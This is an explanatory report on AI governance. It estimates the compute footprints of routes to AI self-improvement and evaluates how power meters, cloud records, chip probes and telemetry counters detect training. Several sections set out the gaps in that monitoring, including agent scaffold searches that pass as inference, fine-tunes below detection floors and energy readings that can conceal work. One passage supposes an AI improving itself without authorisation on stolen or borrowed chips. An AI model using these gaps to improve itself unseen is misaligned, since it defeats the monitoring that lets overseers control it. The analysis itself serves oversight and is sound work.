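# Which routes to AI self-improvement need conspicuous compute and which do not

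## The routes to self-improvement and how to measure their compute

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence is work by an AI system that makes the system or its successor more capable, with or without human help. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known version of the idea, an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design better machines. Self-improvement today is more piecemeal. AI systems write code for the training runs that produce their successors, generate and grade training data, and edit the instructions that steer their own work.

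Some routes to AI self-improvement take a building full of chips for months, while others take a few chips for an afternoon. The difference matters to anyone who relies on compute monitoring, which means watching chips, electricity and data-centre records to learn what AI developers are doing. Watching compute makes sense because developers train and run the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide in such numbers. But monitoring can detect a gain in capability only if the gain shows up in chip use, power use or the records. Whether a sudden gain would do so depends on how the system achieved it and how much compute that took, which we can estimate with fairly simple arithmetic.

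### What can change in an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that uses it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write this as A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets and ordinary use doesn't change. Σ is the scaffold, everything around the weights. It includes the prompts that instruct the model, the memory it can consult, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or code interpreter) and the control program that determines the next step.

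In this notation, an agent improves itself when its own activity leads to a lasting change in θ or Σ. A model reasoning through a hard problem builds up intermediate results, but these vanish when the task ends, and Ren and colleagues exclude them from the pair. An agent usually changes its weights indirectly, by producing data or scores that separate training software then applies, but it can change its scaffold directly by editing a file. Nearly all the compute for a scaffold change goes into finding a good edit and testing it, since the edit itself takes almost none.

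Ren and colleagues describe changes to weights as slow and costly, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo. That is fair as a picture of typical practice, but it puts the dividing line in the wrong place for someone counting chips. Training a frontier model from scratch changes θ, and so does a twenty-minute adjustment on a single server, and the two can differ in compute by a factor of a hundred million or more. There are also ways to get more out of an agent that leave its weights and most of its scaffold alone. For the purpose of measuring compute, the routes are these:

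- New weights from a large training run. The biggest part is usually pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Behind the run stand the experiments that told its developers how to do it.
- Small changes to existing weights. A fine-tune is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data.
- Changes to the scaffold, such as a better prompt, a new tool or a rewritten control program.
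- More inference. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The same agent can reason for longer, make fifty attempts and keep the best, or work as a thousand copies at once.
- Faster software. Better code for running models gets more output from each chip. No single answer improves, but a fixed stock of chips can do more of everything else on the list.

Progress on one route can help another. A better scaffold may write the faster software, and extra inference produces data for the next fine-tune. The routes also differ in when they use compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) separates the one-time compute needed to create an enhancement from the compute needed to run it. In the examples surveyed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes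 less than 0.01%. Running the enhanced model took anywhere from no extra compute to about a hundred times the usual inference. An enhancement that greatly increases inference takes little compute to discover and demonstrate once, but a lot to use at scale.

### From an improvement to chips, power and days

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A language model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of a word. To process a token, the model uses each of its weights (also called parameters) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs twice as much again. Hence two rules of thumb:

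training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

"Active" matters because many large models use only part of their weights for each token. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group Epoch AI fills in its database of models, notes that the same correction applies to the training formula.

To turn FLOP into chip time, divide by the speed at which the chips really work. The common yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, whose peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision; 10¹⁵ is close enough. No real job reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share that a job does reach is its utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. For inference, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* assumes 10%, and its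 author admits that the figure is rough. With 3,600 seconds in an hour:

H100-hours = FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ × utilisation × 3,600)

Dividing the H100-hours by the hours available gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the power per chip gives the total power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's formula multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The footprint of the improvement is the number of chips, the power and the time.

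The same relation can be rearranged to calculate FLOP from hardware records. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the formula as number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. The annex is guidance for companies that must work out whether a model crosses a threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

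Three worked examples fix the scale. They assume 40% utilisation in training and 10% in inference.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is at or near the present frontier. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶, and a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ as a guess for the largest models of 2026. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 700 million H100-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would take roughly 290,000 chips drawing 400 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that training models of GPT-4o's generation took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months.

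Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, the length of about seventy-five novels, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula, or about 3 H100-hours. The developer would probably freeze the original weights and train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. This saves memory but not much arithmetic. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes that 85% of an update's compute remains however small the adapter is.

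The last example is a search for a better scaffold, in which an agent tries variants of its own program. Suppose the search uses 100 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters. This takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 56 H100-hours. A single attempt at a long task often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), so the search could make 200 to 1,000 attempts.

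| Job | FLOP | H100-hours | One way to run it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 10²⁷ | about 700 million | 290,000 chips for 100 days | 400 MW |
| Fine-tune, 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 | 8 chips for 22 minutes | 11 kW |
| Agent search, 100 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 56 | 8 chips for 7 hours | 11 kW |

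The search uses nineteen times as much compute as the fine-tune, even though it doesn't change any weights. The compute for the large run would be enough for about twelve million such searches.

These figures are approximate. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the large run would take 930 million H100-hours, and at 50% it would take 560 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs up to twice as fast, could cut the chip-hours by nearly half without changing the FLOP count. The inference figure is even less certain, because the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, and agents read a lot. Epoch AI estimated that a ChatGPT query uses 0.3 watt-hours with a short question, 2.5 with an input of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 with 100,000. The 10% will also change over time. A November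 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of nominal compute yielded about three-quarters more agent work than a year before. Still, if the estimate for the search were ten times too low, the search would take 560 H100-hours, or about a day on two dozen chips.

### Conspicuous to whom?

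Conspicuous compute is compute whose footprint a stated monitor would notice, and without the monitor the word has no meaning. An electricity company will never see a fine-tune that draws 11 kilowatts for 22 minutes. The cloud company that rented out the server has it on an invoice. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies already hold enough non-confidential data to tell large-scale training from inference and to add up the compute a customer has used. Each monitor has a detection floor, the smallest job that it reliably notices at an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the same improvement can lie far above one floor and far below another. (How low the floors really are is a matter for the next section.)

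Even the largest runs are not necessarily conspicuous. The first of three cases used from here on is an AI company with a large fleet of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used between about 600,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at the upper end, using 1.9 gigawatts. The 10²⁷ FLOP run would occupy a sixth of a fleet the size of OpenAI's for 100 days. If the company moved those chips over from serving users, an outsider who watched only the total power draw might see very little change, although the company's own engineers would almost certainly notice. The agent search would use about a tenth of a second of the whole fleet's time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the companies they rent from would also have records.

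The second case is a state bound by a limit on training. The monitor is an inspector, and what counts as conspicuous depends partly on how the limit is worded. Existing domestic rules suggest what a treaty might look like. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI at the point of use, compared the existing thresholds and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. One was the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in US Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The study also cites four ways to reach frontier capability from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, or using an unusually large amount of compute for inference. Most of these methods would also be useful to a state that signed a limit in good faith.

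The third case is an AI system that improves itself without authorisation, on whatever chips it can rent, steal or borrow. With a thousand H100s it would need about 80 years for the 10²⁷ FLOP run, which makes that route impractical. With eight it could finish the agent search in a working day. Without a copy of its own weights, it cannot fine-tune itself and can only improve its scaffold, using a model that someone else runs. The European Commission treats the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as a serious incident that developers of the most capable models must document and report. That duty would apply whether or not anyone saw the compute.

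### Where estimates go wrong

People who make these conversions tend to count only the final training run, which produces the named model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on these runs with everything three companies spent on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. All R&D compute therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs, at least in money.

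Official definitions can leave out some of the compute that goes into improving a model. The European Commission tells companies to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data they discard, so if a model wrote 100 samples and its developers kept ten, all 100 count. But it lets them leave out the compute for exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It is not obvious that this exemption still applies when an AI system runs the experiments and draws the lessons, as it might during self-improvement.

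In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a batch of tasks, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour what worked. The updated model then attempts the next batch. Applying the factor of 6 to the training tokens counts the compute for adjusting the weights but omits the compute for generating the attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that generates each token, 2 for a forward pass through a reference model used as a comparison, and the usual 6 for the update. Generation is therefore a fifth of the operations, but it takes a much larger share of the chip time because it runs at the low utilisation of inference. If utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for the rest, generation takes half the chip time.

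Measurements support this, and often exceed it. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed a small run of their own and found that generation took 49% of the time in each step, or 58% when the model reasoned for longer. Earlier studies that they cite report 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90%. Gill and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether attempts would succeed or fail, stopped the predictable ones early, and cut the FLOP of a training run by up to 47.3% with little loss in performance.

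The omission also occurs in work on self-improvement. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) trains agents to pass on what they have learned from one attempt to the next, and it plots every comparison against the FLOP of the updates alone. The paper states this clearly, and the choice may be defensible for comparing training methods. But a reader who took the axis for total compute would underestimate it, perhaps by half or more in chip time. Scoring also uses compute. The report on the *Thomson* family of models (2026), which follows the Commission's hardware formula, separately lists 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips that were reserved for grading answers throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. At peak speed, one B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s.

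Prices can lead to overestimates or underestimates of compute. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour, and at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic it would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, should cost 22 cents, but Epoch AI found an average price of $3.50. Estimating compute from that price by assuming full speed would overstate the operations sixteen-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to low utilisation, in which case the price is a tolerable guide to chip-hours but a very poor one to FLOP. Even the estimate of chip-hours would be wrong if the seller had a large profit margin or sold below cost to win customers. Research budgets are also a poor guide to FLOP. Denain and Wu note about their own figures that chips sit idle between experiments, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a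 dollar of final training.

An agent can run its control program on a laptop and send all its model requests to a company that hosts the model elsewhere. The laptop draws perhaps 50 watts, and monitoring it would show some web traffic. The 56 H100-hours of the agent search still happen in the company's data centre, mixed in with other customers' requests. Rules that rely on cloud companies may not cover this arrangement. Heim and colleagues write about firms that rent out raw computing power, and a footnote excludes services that offer ready-made models from their definition. In the unauthorised case, the company hosting the model is best placed to notice. The evidence would be a large bill on an account, since 11 kilowatts for seven hours is too little to stand out in a building that draws hundreds of megawatts.

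## What compute monitoring can detect

Compute monitoring ranges from photographing a data centre from a distance to reading counters inside each chip. The methods differ in what they measure, whose permission they need and how small a job they can detect. Instruments closer to the chip can generally detect smaller jobs but need more cooperation to install. Most of the quantitative results date from 2026, when several small teams tested whether an outsider can tell that a chip or a building is training a model.

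### A site seen from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of twenty monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that infrared imaging can expose an undeclared data centre by this heat. Remote imaging needs nobody's permission, but getting electricity records requires help from the grid company or from a government that can demand them.

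Either kind of evidence can be used to estimate the most computing a site could do. With the figures from the previous section, 100 megawatts supports about 70,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a year. A state would therefore need a very large hidden site or a long time to finish a frontier run in secret. How small a site could escape notice is an open question, but one megawatt would run about 700 H100s, far more than the small fine-tune or the agent search needs.

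The smallest thing this kind of monitoring can detect is a building, and detecting a building reveals little about the jobs running inside it. Ansari points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Some training runs also use little power. According to a figure Ansari cites, the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what a hundred H100s and their cooling draw, and it would be too small to notice in the total for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts.

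### The rhythm of training at a power meter

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had quantified the false alarms of power-based training detection. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) had done so. It considers a meter that an inspector clamps onto a facility's power supply. The operator has to let the inspector in, but after that the meter doesn't depend on the operator's software or staff.

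The method works because the power draw of a large training run follows a regular cycle. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange their results so that they all begin the next step with the same weights. Power draw is high during the calculation and falls by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. No chip can continue until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

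Inference has no such regular rhythm. A server answering requests adds new ones to its batch and drops finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing, and separate servers don't need to run in sync. The difference matters more in larger facilities, because synchronized swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while independent swings grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, synchronized swings add up to 10,000 times the swing of a single chip, and independent swings to about 100 times.

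Data centre operators keep their power recordings private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. They made 200 five-minute recordings in which a large training run took up most of the load, and another 200 in which inference took its place. The training run's beat is harder to find than a fixed frequency because it changes when an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the run, which can last from seconds to hours. Their program cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second frames, works out which frequencies are strong in each frame, and searches for the best slowly changing path through them. The technique comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

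At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected every run whose pace varied little and 96% of those whose pace varied most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the pace varied by 0.4 cycles per second. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records energy every 15 minutes would not show the beat.

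A one percent false alarm rate would also flag an honest operator about three times a day, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. The remedy is to combine evidence across windows. When Kimpson and colleagues did this over a whole day, with a stricter threshold, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

The reliability of these figures depends on the simulation. The training half uses a model that Ko and Zhu built to study power grid stability, with settings taken from published measurements. The authors built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. Since the inference half sets the alarm threshold, the false-alarm rate is probably the less reliable of the two figures.

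The simulated data centre was always running some training, even when no alarm was due. In both versions, four small training runs and four fine-tunes shared a tenth of the peak load, and the alarm threshold was set with these jobs running, so in effect they are permitted. Each job had 1.25% of the peak load, which in a 100-megawatt data centre is enough for about 900 H100s. In a day, 900 H100s could carry out about 7,000 fine-tunes of the size worked out in the previous section.

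The detection floor is above that 1.25%, but it's hard to say by how much. The program raised the alarm every time even when the main run's share fell to a fifth of the load. But in those simulations the smaller training jobs grew to fill the gap, so the program may have been responding to one of them instead. An alarm also doesn't show how large the job is, so an inspector would have to use total energy to work that out.

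### How much computation the total energy can hide

Every operation costs energy, so it seems that an inspector could read the meter and calculate how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this works badly. They write a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. If r were constant, the inspector could subtract the overhead and divide. On an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, r ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic takes far more energy than 8-bit, and some of it from the data. Even within one 16-bit format, the most expensive operations cost twice as much as the cheapest.

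The same energy reading therefore fits a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. If the inspector knows what work the operator declared and in which number format it ran, the reading cannot exclude undeclared operations up to the smaller of two limits. The first is the unexplained energy divided by the least energy an operation can take. The second is the number of operations that fit into the chip's remaining time.

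In the worst case this came to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the period. The ratio can exceed one because it counts capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip's rated speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic. The figure is an upper bound because it combines several pessimistic assumptions that may never all hold at once. But in one test of two jobs that used the same total energy, the second did extra work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this kind of check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, so the check is a weak constraint.

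Further checks and assumptions lower the ceiling to 0.059. One requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Another assumes the undeclared work is limited to two configurations of a language-model layer that happened to be measured.

The paper measured single A100s and offers no formula for a whole facility. If 0.059 nevertheless held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained margin would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than five years to complete within that margin. The agent search from the previous section could run about 25,000 times a day.

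### Cloud companies' records

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using because it records which machines each customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter these rental records. Cloud companies also collect data on power use and network traffic between machines to keep their systems healthy, and some collect data on how busy each chip and its memory are. They normally don't look at customers' code or data. This monitoring requires only the cloud company's cooperation, but Ansari adds that each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out privately owned data centres.

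Multiplying the number of rented chips by the hours rented and each chip's peak speed gives the most computing a customer could have done on them, whatever the job was.

Cloud billing records include even the 22-minute fine-tune, but a billing record does not by itself flag a job for review. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to look for frontier-scale work and ignore the vast majority of jobs. They expect a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips almost constantly, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the outside. A small fine-tune shows none of these signs. In practice, the smallest job a company can detect from its cloud records depends on the threshold it sets for looking.

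A high floor helps limit false alarms. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs of ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster at MIT. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in production, where a false positive could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 jobs, ten of which mattered, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless jobs, and only about one flag in fifty would be right. Lowering the floor to include every eight-chip job would make that ratio much worse.

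### A probe on one chip

A facility meter measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and took about ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Each model ran inference and three forms of training, ten times each.

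The classifier first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

The once-a-second beat is a weak sign of training on a single chip, because the chip has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle on a single A100 changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The clearest sign at this scale is a brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights, a step that mostly moves data in and out of memory. Every training trace in the collection contained at least one complete update.

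This lowers the detection floor to a few seconds of training on one chip, low enough to catch even the small fine-tune. It requires a probe on every chip, physical access, and probably inspectors on site. There are 17,280 five-second windows in a day, so if 3% of them gave a false alarm, each chip would produce about 500 false alarms a day. In practice, an inspector would wait for several alarms in a row.

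Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a program that learns what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. The experiment used a current probe on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings and a very small model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. An alarm began when three of five successive windows did not match the declared work. The test day's recordings included 188 usable episodes of training during declared inference, the shortest lasting five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

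It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. For text generation alone, Kimpson can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 6.3 false alarms an hour. The check also depends on a good reference recording. When the recording covered a few minutes of one day, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. With an incomplete or corrupt reference, it can miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

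There is also some evidence that classifiers do not work reliably outside the experiment they were built for. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training, and the other labelled only 2.4% that way. Both projects used an H200 and the same kind of probe, so 97% accuracy in one experiment is a weak guide to the false alarms in another data centre.

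### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already produce readings of their own condition, and the cheapest way to monitor them would be to collect these readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, taken once a second. They include power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and traffic to and from the chip, but nothing about the model or its data.

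Their collection covers 93 training, 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads, although the paper's table lists only 16 non-AI ones. They ran these on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, for about 117 chip-hours in total. The classifier only judged whether a chip was training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. When they left one type of chip out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that type, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%.

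About 3% of the non-training windows produced a false alarm. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips serving users would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator could raise the threshold, or respond only when many connected chips trigger alarms together. Either choice would increase the minimum size of training run that monitoring can detect, so it might miss a single-server fine-tune that the counters could otherwise reveal.

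A cloud company can trust the counters on its own chips, but an inspector who receives readings from a data centre's owner can trust them only if the hardware protects them from tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a job used and how the cluster was connected, and says that such chips would have to resist physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

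Operators who try to hide training can lower the chance of detection, but hiding can also cost them extra compute.

### Training or inference, but not what for

The entries below apply the evidence to the three jobs from the previous section. They assume a large data centre and an operator who isn't hiding anything. The entries for chip-level monitors also assume that the laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

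| Monitor | Who must cooperate | Frontier run (290,000 chips, 100 days) | Fine-tune (8 chips, 22 minutes) | Agent search (8 chips, 7 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote imaging or grid records | Nobody, or the grid company | Shows a large site, but not its purpose | Invisible | Invisible |
| Facility power meter | The site's operator, to admit the meter | Shows as training | Lost in the background | Lost in the background |
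| Cloud company's records | The cloud company | Obvious | On the invoice, but unlikely to stand out | On the invoice, but unlikely to stand out |
| Probe on every chip | The operator, to give physical access | Shows as training | Probably shows as training | Shows as inference |
| Counters on every chip | The operator, plus tamper-resistant hardware if nobody trusts the operator | Shows as training | Probably shows as training | Shows as inference |

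Better instruments can detect the fine-tune, but for the agent search they only show that eight chips were running a model. The classifiers of Gargiulo and Kulp and of Rahman and Tajdari separate training from other work, and Kimpson's program separates declared from undeclared work. None of these programs has an output for "inference that is improving an AI system", and it is difficult to see how one could. A model debugging its own control program does the same kind of arithmetic on the same kind of text as a model debugging a customer's program. The two differ in what the text says and what somebody does with the output, neither of which affects the current in the cable.

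Checking chips against declared work could miss an agent's search for a better scaffold, even though the check doesn't depend on recognising training. Suppose the AI company with a large fleet declares that its chips serve a certain model, and an agent uses that model for the search. The chips would be reading prompts and generating text, as declared. Kimpson didn't test this case, but there is no obvious reason the program would raise an alarm.

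Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case because it changes the weights but spends much of its chip time on inference. The simulated facility ran ordinary training, fine-tuning and serving, but no workload with long stretches of inference between weight updates. A reinforcement-learning run on thousands of chips might therefore be harder to detect at the meter than the 96% figure suggests. A probe or counter should still detect the updates if it is on a chip where they happen.

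A facility meter could also detect a large agent search by mistaking it for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk jobs, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, may repeat in a regular cycle and look like training. They tested several detection programs on recordings of five kinds of non-training load with such a cycle, and every program labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. An agent that tests thousands of variants of itself on a big enough share of a data centre might set off the same false alarm. An inspector would then find no training run and would need to establish the purpose of the testing.

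## Large training runs

Pretraining a new frontier model leaves the largest footprint of any route to self-improvement. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a single H100 about 79,000 years, so it requires a great many chips. How long such runs stay conspicuous depends on whether a developer can split the work between sites and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed.

### Why pretraining needs a large cluster

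In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its errors fall fairly predictably as training compute grows. Each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Developers spend the extra compute on a bigger model and more text together. A commenter in the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 120 training tokens per active parameter for a frontier model. With N active parameters, the run then takes

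6 × N × 120N = 720N² FLOP

With 10²⁷ FLOP, the model would have about 1.2 trillion parameters and train on about 140 trillion tokens of text. Ten times the compute would train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text.

A model of that size doesn't fit on one chip. The same commenter expects it to have at least 5 to 10 trillion total parameters, most of them inactive for any given token. At one byte each, 10 trillion parameters would fill the memory of sixteen servers with eight H100s apiece. Training needs several times as much memory, since the chips also have to store the changes they are calculating for the parameters. The model therefore has to be split across many chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

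A large run also uses many copies of the model, each reading different text, and the copies have to combine their updates before the next step. An update for 10 trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 20 terabytes. Sending that over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second would take almost half an hour, while the training runs Kimpson and colleagues simulated finish a step about once a second. This is the main reason developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

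More chips shorten a run only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A developer can give each step a bigger batch of text, but the returns diminish. Kimpson and colleagues use a 2018 model by McCandlish and colleagues, in which a step on a batch of size B achieves the fraction B/(B + K) of the best possible progress. K is the critical batch size, which depends on how much the right update varies between examples. The number of steps is proportional to 1 + K/B, and the total compute to B + K. Going from a batch of K to a batch of 4K cuts the number of steps by 38% but multiplies the compute by 2.5.

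A very slow training run misses out on better chips and methods that arrive before it finishes. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, with a 90% interval of roughly six to fourteen months. Frontier runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027. But the limit is economic, so a state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency could exceed it. Spreading 10²⁷ FLOP over three years would take about 26,000 H100s and 37 megawatts, instead of 290,000 H100s and 400 megawatts.

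### Frontier runs and the sites that hold them

Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The leading models of 2026 are probably at least twice as large. The forum commenter calculates that 200,000 H100s drawing 300 megawatts, at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, and considers about 10²⁷ reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October the New York Times put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷. The forum figure starts from a guess about how much of its power a company would give to one run, so its agreement with the Times figure is only moderately reassuring. A frontier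 run in late 2026 probably takes 200 to 400 megawatts for about three months, a range that allows for either number format.

The largest sites now have more computing capacity than runs of that size need. Epoch AI estimates each site's power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. The last column of the table below converts capacity into the time the whole site would need to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The table includes one of China's largest sites, with data from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

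| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX), Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 20 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 35 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 28 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 38 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 38 |
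| Horinger (Huawei), Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 360 |

In August 2024 the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and would have needed a year for this run. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. A frontier run can now use a fifth of the largest site, where it once needed all of it.

An outside observer can infer only a limited amount from a site's size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that a site need not serve a single run, and that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time. For a 1,000-megawatt site, an error of that size is as large as the power draw of a whole frontier run. The same ranking, dated 6 November, listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, 300 less than the newer estimate in the table.

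Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. With the same split, the AI company with a large fleet would need a third of its research compute for the 290,000-chip run, and it could make room by postponing experiments.

A state with only Horinger's chips would have to devote the entire site to training for a year, and each H100-equivalent there draws about two and a half times as much power as one at Colossus 2.

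### Reinforcement learning at scale

After pretraining, developers train frontier models further with reinforcement learning, which has a quite different compute footprint. In each round, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and an update changes the model's weights. The servers that generate attempts then have to load the new weights.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt is 20,000 tokens long. Generating these 1.28 billion tokens takes 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and updating the model on them takes four times as many. But if the hardware runs at 10% utilisation during generation and 40% during the update, each step takes about 710 H100-hours. In most measured runs, generation takes more than half the time.

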